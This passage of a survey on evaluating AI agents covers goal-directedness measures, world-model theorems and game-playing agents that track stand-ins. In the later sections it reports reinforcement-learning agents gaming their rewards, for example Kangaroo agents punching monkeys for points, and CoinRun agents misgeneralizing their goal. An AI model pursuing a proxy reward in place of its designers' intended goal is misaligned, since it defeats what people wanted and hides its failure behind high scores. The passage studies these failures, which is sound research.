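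The score also can't separate means from ends, whereas cutting a causal link can. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions are related to an outcome only through another variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. The mouse on the ice would score at least as high for its position as for the cheese. A high score also doesn't require any ability to adapt, so a thermostat could get one for keeping a room at 20 degrees. The score describes behavior only in the situations the system normally encounters, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that repeating the measurement under interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely correlate with them.

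Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, take the goal as given and ask how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue it:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score).

In one task, a model measures two blocks with a noisy instrument, as often as it likes, and then builds the tallest tower it can from them. To find the score it could achieve, the researchers first test how accurately it estimates a block's height when that is its only task. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimeters, and that the model should be able to reach 17 given its measuring ability but reaches 16. It has made half the possible improvement, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. Comparing the model with its own ability avoids mistaking a lack of skill for a lack of effort. Most of the models they tested in the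 spring of 2025 fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Those models are now several generations old, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues tested a model's behavior and examined its internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids toward a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole grid visible as text. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. These changes alter which moves are correct but not what each move does, so they do not test adaptation in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

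Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether something is a means or an end. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. About half of random mistakes would also be toward the key, since two of the four directions usually lead closer to any given square. In a third grid, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3 percent of the time.

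So the key was mostly a means to the goal, but it also had some attraction of its own. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its internal representation of the grid. They trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, and it got roughly 70 percent of squares right. They then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on that grid, as were 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real one.

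This suggests that some failures occurred because the model represented the grid inaccurately, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal. But on open grids, where two moves are often equally good, many matches would occur by chance. In the most maze-like grids, where chance matches are rarer, the share of mistakes that fit the reconstructed grid fell to 37.4 percent. In preliminary tests, editing the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so it is still unclear whether the model uses the decoded information.

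### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls into it whichever way it moves, so a mouse seeking the black hole looks the same as one wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues' score would be zero here if the mouse's moves make no difference to the outcome, and they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. This seems enough to answer that example.

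Identifying the exact goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable when several agents respond to one another, as they do in most real settings.

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. To call some goals meaningful and others not, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring the description that predicts best.

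Kenton and colleagues accept part of this, and show that their own labels depend on which variables the experimenter includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct readings. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the experimenter leaves out only the blueprint, and the goal if the experimenter leaves out only the readings. MacDermott and colleagues add that the same mouse can count as an agent or not, depending on whether the experimenter labels some variables as mechanisms.

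However, the choice of variables does not determine the result of an experiment. Once a tester has decided to reverse the ice, other observers can check whether the mouse changes direction. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these scores can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them, and they recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations.

Further experiments can narrow down what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A tester could put cheese on one side and yellow soap on the other. If the mouse goes to the soap as often as to the cheese, it is probably following the color. If it always goes to the cheese, it may be following the smell, and the tester would need another experiment to find out.

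## Whether successful control shows that an agent models its environment

An agent that changes its behavior when its actions start to have different effects must have some information about those effects. Many researchers have made the stronger claim that any agent that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. If so, an evaluator could infer from good control alone that an agent has a model.

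Whether successful control shows that an agent models its environment depends on what counts as a model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use the term "world model" for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. In the theorems about control, "model" has several other meanings.

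### The good regulator theorem

The best-known version of the claim comes from *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances include the wind and the bird's angle of flight, the system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They call regulation successful when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, meaning it is as predictable as possible.

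Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible responds to each state of the system with one fixed action. If an optimal regulator's actions in some state led to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by shifting probability toward whichever of those outcomes is more common overall, so it would not be optimal. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can keep one and drop the rest. Doing this for every state leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. The proof assumes that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities and that the regulator's action can depend on the state.

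Such a rule may contain no information about the system. Suppose that water enters a tank through a valve, from a pipe whose pressure varies. A regulator that always keeps the valve shut holds the level constant, so it is optimal, and its rule is "shut" at every pressure. The measure of success also ignores whether the level is the right one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, object that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator acts deterministically, not that it has learned anything. The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, despite its title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, though they call such regulators unnecessarily complex.

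### Sensing the cause or sensing the error

Some regulators, such as thermostats, work by correcting errors. Conant and Ashby called this method primitive and inferior because some error has to occur first. They gave a cow as an example of a better regulator. Its brain generates more heat when its blood cools, but if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold and its blood gets warmer without cooling first.

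Kennaway takes nearly the opposite view, that calculating a response from sensed disturbances "does not work". The controller can't oppose a disturbance it doesn't sense, and any mistake in its model of the environment causes a further error. Kennaway gives an example in which only part of the disturbance can be measured. A controller that perfectly canceled that part and ignored the rest would let the controlled variable vary about seven times as much as it does under the feedback controller, which measures no disturbances. If errors accumulate, as when a car drifts across a lane, a small constant mistake in measuring a sideways push would carry the car further off course every second.

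The two sides make different assumptions about what the regulator can sense. If it can sense every cause in advance and has the right response to each, waiting for an error only makes its control worse. If it can't sense some causes, it needs feedback. The cow has both. Kennaway accepts that a model and sensed disturbances can improve a controller that also senses the variable it controls, but argues that only sensing that variable is indispensable.

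### The internal model principle

A related theorem in engineering is the internal model principle, which Wikipedia credits to a 1976 paper by B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham. It states that if a controller completely removes the lasting effect of a class of disturbances, and still does so when the system's properties change slightly, the controller must contain something that can generate disturbances of that class. The original theorem applies to linear systems and to disturbances that follow a fixed equation, such as constants, steady rises and sine waves.

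Kennaway's first controller, which accumulates error with a gain of 100 per second, shows why. Its output stays constant when the error is zero, so it can cancel a constant disturbance completely. But if the disturbance rises by 1 degree every second, the output has to fall by 1 degree every second, which it does only while there is an error, so the error settles at 1/100 of a degree. A higher gain would shrink this error, but to remove it the controller would have to accumulate error twice, so that its output could keep changing while the error was zero. To cancel a sine wave completely, it would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

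In the internal model principle, a "model" is a copy of the disturbance's pattern over time. Kennaway's controller contains a model of a constant disturbance, but nothing in it represents windows, weather or the heater's power. It therefore satisfies the principle and also supports Kennaway's claim that control does not require a model of the environment. The principle does not apply to a proportional thermostat, because such a thermostat always leaves some error.

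An evaluator can also use the principle in reverse, to infer what an agent contains from the disturbances it cancels. If an agent's error disappears under a constant push but not under a steadily growing one, the agent probably has a single integrator, meaning it accumulates error over time once. If it cancels a rhythmic push at one frequency much better than at neighboring frequencies, it probably contains something tuned to that frequency. These inferences are safest for small disturbances, because a nonlinear policy responds to them almost linearly.

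### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that applies to every good regulator. An observer decides which joint states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some of those states form a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief about which environment states are possible.

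Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it rises above 22, and the temperature overshoots by at most a degree. The room is then between 19 and 22 degrees while the heater is on, and between 20 and 23 while it is off. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs, which it updates whenever it switches.

The theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps and needs few other assumptions. However, the beliefs may be trivial. The regulator that always keeps the valve shut believes only that the pressure could be anything. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why simple robots seem to manage without a model. They also stress that another observer, with a different idea of which states are good, might attribute different beliefs to the same system. An evaluator learns little from finding that an agent has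 a model in this sense, because every successful agent has one.

### Reading a probability from a switching point

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, which is a stronger requirement than success in one environment. They show how to work out a causal model from the agent's choices.

For example, an agent decides each evening whether to cover the seedlings in a greenhouse. Covering them is worth 6 points. Leaving them uncovered is worth 10 points if there is no frost and nothing if there is, so the agent should cover them when the chance of frost is above 40 percent. The tester knows these point values and wants to learn what the agent's choices imply about frost.

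1. The tester tells the agent that the vent will be open, and the agent covers the seedlings. So far, this shows only that the implied chance of frost, p, is above 40 percent.
2. The tester offers a gamble. With probability q, the vent will be open and frost will form or not as usual. Otherwise, the tester will heat the greenhouse so that no frost can form. The chance of frost is now qp.
3. The tester lowers q until the agent stops covering the seedlings. If this happens at q = 0.5, then 0.5p = 0.4, so p is 80 percent.
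4. The tester repeats this with the vent shut. The agent now leaves the seedlings uncovered, so the tester mixes in nights with certain frost instead. The chance of frost is qp + (1 − q). If the agent switches at q = 0.75, then p is 20 percent.
5. The tester leaves the vent to its usual causes. If the switching point now implies a 35 percent chance of frost, the vent must be open on a quarter of nights, because 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35.

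The agent's choices therefore imply that opening the vent raises the chance of frost from 20 to 80 percent. The general proof works backward in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the payoff to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

According to the theorem, if the agent chooses optimally under every such mixture of changes, its choices are enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. This holds for almost all environments. One exception is an environment where a variable affects how widely the payoff varies but not its average, since such a variable never changes the best decision.

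The qualifier "almost all" relies on the same kind of measure-zero argument that failed for regulated systems. This seems less of a problem here, because the tester can hold other variables fixed while testing each link, which stops the effects of different paths from canceling.

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also bound the error for agents with some regret, the amount by which an agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. In the greenhouse, an agent that may lose up to half a point could switch anywhere between a 35 and a 45 percent chance of frost. A true p of 80 percent could then look like anything from 71 to 91 percent. If the agent may lose only a twentieth of a point, the range shrinks to between 79 and 81 percent. Errors can also hide weak causal links, so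 the recovered graph may miss some real arrows, but it contains no false ones.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one binary decision and two hidden binary variables. They used simulated choices, so the experiment tests the method but does not show that trained networks meet its conditions.

The method also assumes the tester knows the agent's payoffs. If covering the seedlings were worth 8 points to the agent, it would switch at a 20 percent chance of frost, and the result in step 3 would mean p was 40 percent instead of 80. The tester can check this by first offering nights on which a lottery with known odds decides whether there is frost. An agent with the assumed payoffs will switch at 40 percent.

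### Agents that pursue many goals

The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the parts of the environment that influence the payoff, so it excludes most control and reinforcement learning tasks. It can apply to covering seedlings, which does not change whether frost forms, but not to steering a car, which changes where the car is. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but their proof does not cover them.

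In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allow actions to change the environment. They vary the agent's goal rather than the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent sees the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and chooses its actions deterministically. A "model" here is an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

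The method again involves finding a switching point. Suppose that a push opens a sticky door 70 percent of the time. A tester tells a robot to push the door ten times, closing it between attempts, and to bet beforehand on how many times it will open. The robot turns left to bet on at most k times, or right to bet on more. Its goal is to win the bet.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
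|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

An optimal robot switches at k = 7. The tester subtracts 0.5 and divides by the number of attempts, 10, to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the robot would switch at k = 70 and the estimate would be 0.695.

For imperfect agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

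√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here p is the true probability, and n is the depth of the goal, or the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in order. A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, and one with 100 attempts has a depth of 201. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For the door, a perfect agent has a maximum error of 0.145 with ten attempts and 0.046 with 100. An agent with a failure rate of 90 percent on the 100-attempt goal has the same bound as a perfect agent on the ten-attempt goal, so even poor performance on long goals requires considerable information about the environment.

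The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an accident has a 1 percent chance of following an action, the bound for a perfect agent with 100 attempts is as large as the probability itself. An agent that treated the accident as impossible could still meet a failure rate of 50 percent on these bets. Evaluators worried about rare disasters should therefore test for them directly.

Agents that optimize only for the next step need no model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind provide no information about the transition probabilities. Its policy could be equally good in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever those effects are.

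The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and a simpler version of the method then recovered transition probabilities from their choices.

| Steps of training data | Average error, goal depth 10 | Average error, goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

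Longer goals helped much more with the well-trained agents, probably because the others had poor information to recover. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the average errors were still fairly small. The agents already planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model the researchers built in, but not whether it works on agents trained without one.

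Recovering the transition probabilities would also take many questions in larger environments. Even this environment has 2,000 of them. With 100 attempts, a tester who halved the range of k each time would need about seven questions per probability, or about 14,000 in total.

A more basic objection is that a policy can contain information that the agent doesn't use as a model. A giant table listing the best action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues accept this and say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

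*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem to environments that the agent observes only partly and allows for randomness. It also proves that agents less general than the original theorem required contain enough information to compute a model.

### What success allows an evaluator to infer

An evaluator can infer from good control in one environment that the agent copes with the disturbances that occurred there. The thermostat and the system that reads the outdoor temperature did equally well through an ordinary winter, though only the second had any information about how weather affects the house.

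Success in many environments is stronger evidence, but an agent can also achieve it by using feedback instead of knowledge of its environment. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through cold weather, open windows and crowds of visitors without representing any of them. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's result because their agent has to decide without seeing the results and correcting itself. An evaluator who wants evidence of a model should therefore prevent the agent from correcting its mistakes. For example, the evaluator could tell a driving agent that the road is icy and ask it to choose a braking point before the car moves. This test works only with agents that can use such a description.

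The changes also have to be ones that an agent without the model would handle badly. For example, opening a window would reveal the weakness of the system that reads the outdoor temperature, but testing it over fifty different winters would not. Similarly, to find out which internal model the medical AI described earlier has, an evaluator would have to ask it to choose a treatment for patients whose blood pressure a drug holds constant.

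Success with many goals in one environment supports a different conclusion from success across many changes to the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal if it knows how likely each next state is, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. For example, it might know that an alarm and a power cut usually happen together after a certain action. That is enough to plan with until somebody disconnects the alarm. The agent then also needs to know whether the alarm was causing the power cuts.

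The training data can show in advance that an agent's success is unreliable. If the data fit both causal directions equally well, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that no training method can guarantee good decisions after every change. An agent trained on such data may still pass a test by guessing the right direction, so the evaluator should repeat the test on agents trained in environments where the opposite direction is true.

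## Game-playing agents that track a stand-in for the intended object

An agent can earn full reward by tracking a stand-in, a variable that normally changes with the one its designers intended it to track, as with color and shape in the mazes described earlier. Video games are a good place to look for stand-ins because a tester can edit the game so that the two variables change independently.

### An opponent that follows the ball

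In Pong, a video game based on table tennis, two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen and try to hit a ball past each other. The first to 21 points wins. In the version researchers usually train agents on, a short program controls the opponent's paddle, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below.

The opponent is therefore a control system that keeps its paddle level with the ball, so closely that the paddle's height is almost a copy of the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights, recorded every ten frames while a random player played for 100,000 frames. An agent can therefore tell the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which may be easier than watching the ball because the ball flickers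 on the screen.

After building a game-playing agent whose decisions people can read, Delfosse and colleagues discovered that agents can track a stand-in for the intended object. Their agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses a move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. In the Pong situation they examined, the agent chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

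They then edited the game in two ways. In one version, the opponent's paddle is invisible but plays as usual. In the other, the paddle stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, so its height no longer matches the ball's as the ball travels toward the agent. In the ordinary game, where scores run from −21 to 21, the readable agent averaged about 17 and a standard neural network about 16. With the opponent hidden, both did no better than random play, which scores about −21.

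Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six standard agents on the version of Pong with the motionless opponent. Five of them fell from scores between 5 and 20 to scores between −13 and −18, slightly better than random play. The sixth, trained with a method called IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, so an agent can learn Pong without depending heavily on the opponent's movements.

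Delfosse and colleagues repaired their readable agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. It then played both the ordinary game and the hidden-opponent version well, winning with steep shots that the opponent could not reach. This shows that a player who watches only the ball can win the hidden-opponent version. But the retrained agent never receives the opponent's position, so hiding the paddle can't affect it, and its success is not further evidence that the original agent used the opponent's paddle.

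*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) reports an earlier case of the problem that Delfosse and colleagues describe as previously unknown. Neuwirth and Riley were building a Pong exhibit for visitors to play, and their first computer opponent followed the ball only when it was approaching and moved at random otherwise. Agents trained against this opponent never scored above 15 points, even after 10,000 rounds of training. Agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds, but they played no better than chance against the first opponent or a person.

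Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents used the opponent's paddle to help locate the ball, which was only 2 pixels wide. They enlarged the ball to 6 pixels, and the resulting agent outperformed their other agents and could compete with a person. This supports their explanation, since an agent needs a stand-in less when the intended object is easy to see.

### What the importance maps showed

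An importance map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's scores for its possible moves changed. Their Pong agent beat the computer opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was predictable.

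Delfosse and colleagues found that their own agents could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. Their maps for the same agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play because a good player watches the ball and aims away from the opponent.

The maps may have been accurate, since the opponent's paddle did affect the agents' moves, but a map does not show what an agent uses an object for. A map would highlight the paddle both for an agent that aims away from the opponent and for one that uses the paddle to find the ball. Hiding the paddle distinguishes the two, because only the second agent needs it to return the ball.

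A saliency map can also miss a dependence. If the ball and the opponent's paddle carry the same information, blurring either one may change little because the agent can still use the other. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, and their agent had a memory that could still have held the ball's rough position from earlier frames. The dark area around the ball is therefore weak evidence that the agent did not use it.

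Greydanus and colleagues had more success with a shortcut they planted. They trained agents with a row of pixels added to the top of the screen that showed which move an expert agent would probably make. The saliency maps helped non-experts recognize when an agent was succeeding for the wrong reasons. But these pixels have no proper use in the game, so any highlight on them is suspicious in a way that a highlight on the opponent's paddle is not.

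### Why researchers make the games easier

If an agent does worse after someone speeds up the ball, the reason may be that the game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore made most of their changes simplify the game, since a player who understands it should handle a simpler version at least as well as the original. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of 33 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari edits the console's memory while a game runs. To make the opponent in Pong motionless, for example, it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height while the ball is heading toward the agent.

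Blüml and colleagues tested agents on variations of 17 games. They list 32 variations, though they give the number as 30 in one place. The agents had trained only on the original games and could not learn during the tests. Every type of agent did worse on the variations overall. The readable agents lost the least, about 20 percent. The IMPALA agents still averaged above expert human level, but lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

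The human study used those 15 games, with one variation each. Each person practiced one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. The analysis included 128 people. The table compares some of their scores with those of IMPALA agents and agents trained with PPO, another standard method. Each cell gives the score on the original game, then on the variation.

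| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all the cars on the road stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars always give chase | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
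| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and lost about a third of their score on Ms. Pac-Man. The constant chase in Bank Heist makes the game harder in one way, but each robbery also earns more points. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned routes that did not work in the new maze. Neither variation seems clearly easier than the original game, so the agents' losses on them are weaker evidence.

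The comparison with people has other weaknesses. People always played the variation last, when they had more practice, and they could keep learning as they played it. At least one instruction page, for Freeway, also described the change in advance. In Pong, people scored only about 5 points above random play on the original game, so their scores had little room to fall. The study supports the claim that most of the variations are no harder for people, but it does not fairly compare how well people and agents adapt without practice.

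### What a lower score can mean

Blüml and colleagues take the agents' losses on easier games as proof that the agents rely on shortcuts. This seems too strong, because a loss on an easier game makes difficulty an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out several others.

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of blocks. Turning the paddle and ball red reduced the PPO agent's score from 391 to 4. The agent sees the game in shades of gray, so the new color changed the brightness of the paddle and ball, and the agent probably no longer recognized them. An agent that received only the shapes and positions of the objects scored 259 before the change and 256 after it. The PPO agent does not seem to have been tracking a stand-in here, unless the ball's usual brightness counts as one. The same agent did as well as before when all the blocks turned red, so unfamiliar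 images are not always a problem.

In Kangaroo, by contrast, the stand-in is in the reward itself. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue. Agents therefore learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, and they score nothing when there are no monkeys. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo, their readable agent completed the level.

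Some cases are ambiguous. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at aliens from behind shields. Moving the shields three pixels to the right, a change people often don't notice, reduced one standard agent's score from 4,173 to 475. The agent may have used the shields as landmarks for aiming, which would make them a stand-in for its own position, or its network may respond erratically to images that differ slightly from those in training.

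A tester can separate these explanations by predicting the direction of the agent's mistakes as well as their number. Suppose that one Pong agent finds the ball from the opponent's paddle, while another follows the ball but is easily confused by unfamiliar images:

| Change to the game | Agent that uses the opponent's paddle | Agent that unfamiliar images confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the score display | plays normally | may fail |
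| Hide the opponent's paddle | fails | may fail |
| Hold the opponent's paddle still | moves to where that paddle would normally mean the ball was going | may miss in any direction |
| Draw the opponent's paddle 10 pixels too high | misses mostly on the high side | misses in no consistent direction |

Both agents could score −21 with the opponent hidden, so the score alone does not distinguish them. If the agent uses the paddle, the error in the last row should also grow with the size of the shift. The readable Pong agent's decision tree already provides separate evidence of what that agent uses. For the ordinary neural networks, reliance on the paddle is the most likely explanation, particularly since Neuwirth and Riley's agents failed against an opponent that was fully visible and still moving. But a test of direction would be more convincing than another low score.

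### A coin that is always at the end

The same problem of interpretation is easier to solve when an agent fails at its task but still does something else well. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left and must jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

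These agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, whereas an agent that could not handle unfamiliar images would probably have died or got stuck. So they had kept their skills but used them to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability.

Counting collected coins is a poor test of whether an agent tracks the coin, because the agent can run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The paper notes that the difference could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated a baseline by checking how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often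 than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but doesn't show why the agent goes to the end. It might be heading for the wall there or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times, and every time they went straight through and kept moving right.

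The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images with and without a coin. The estimates rose near the end of the level, but the coin made no detectable difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent passed through. So the critic's estimate depended on being next to the wall, while the agent's actions followed the direction. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

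Two further experiments show how other stand-ins can arise:

- *Color and shape.* Agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When they had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went to the gem 89 percent of the time.
- *Means and ends.* Agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

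Training on more levels does not necessarily prevent these mistakes. The agent in *CoinRun* trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it appeared.

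### Copying a driver who brakes

An agent that learns by copying an expert's recorded actions can track a different kind of stand-in. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a standard example in which a car's dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. An agent that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it.

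Suppose a recording has 200 frames, the driver brakes from frame 101 to frame 120, and the brake light turns on and off one frame later. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 99 percent of frames. It misses only frame 101, when the driver has started to brake but the light is still off, and frame 121, when the driver has stopped braking but the light is still on. When this policy drives, however, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking and the policy brakes only when the light is on.

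The feedback loop caused the problem, because the driver's earlier actions had shaped what the camera recorded. A longer recording would not correct the mistake, just as more data would not correct a line fitted in a closed loop. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical result as low error on recorded data and poor performance when the agent is in control.

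de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that this happens in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving. They found that giving an agent more information could make it perform worse. In the example, an agent that couldn't see the dashboard would have to learn from the road.

Their solution is to first train policies for different causal graphs, each with its own assumption about which observations influence the expert. They then find the right graph by letting the policies act or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. In the example, it would be very hard to tell from the recording alone whether a policy depends on the light or the road, but the one that depends on the light would fail as soon as it had to drive.

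Pfrommer and colleagues change the state in which the expert starts, so they don't need to ask the expert extra questions or measure the agent's reward. In the braking example, one could choose at random whether the light is on at the start. The light would then be unrelated to earlier braking, so if it made no difference to the driver's first action, the agent could safely ignore it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an observation that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a jointed arm.

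The same confusion can occur in a learned reward. *Causal Machine Learning* reports that Tien and colleagues trained reward functions on people's preferences between pairs of robot behaviors. In all three tasks they studied, the functions picked up features that merely correlated with what people preferred, even when trained on many comparisons.

### Walking without sensing

In the Pong and braking examples, agents depended on a signal they were not supposed to need. An agent can also succeed without the signals that a task seems to require. A walking robot normally has sensors for its posture and movement, but a policy that walks well may not be using them to stay upright.

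*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin et al., 2023) compares trained neural networks with a much simpler policy, a set of oscillators that produce a repeating pattern of desired positions for each joint, regardless of the robot's sensor readings. The policy has only tens of parameters. A search algorithm tries different values for them and keeps those that make the robot walk well.

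Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) write in *Position* that the oscillators were competitive with the trained networks on the usual walking tests. A good score on those tests therefore doesn't show that a policy responds to the robot's posture. Adding sensor noise distinguished the two, because the networks' performance fell sharply while the oscillators kept working. The oscillators also worked on a real robot without special preparation, but the trained networks failed.

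Noise affected the networks, so they were using their sensors. The test for the controlled variable, with pushes as the disturbance, could show whether they used the sensors to keep their balance.

Even the oscillator robot uses some feedback. Its oscillators set the pattern of steps in an open loop, but a second controller turns the desired joint positions into forces, and controllers of this type normally measure each joint's position to correct its error. A tester would therefore find control by disturbing a single joint, but might not find it by tilting the whole robot.

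### Agents with broader training

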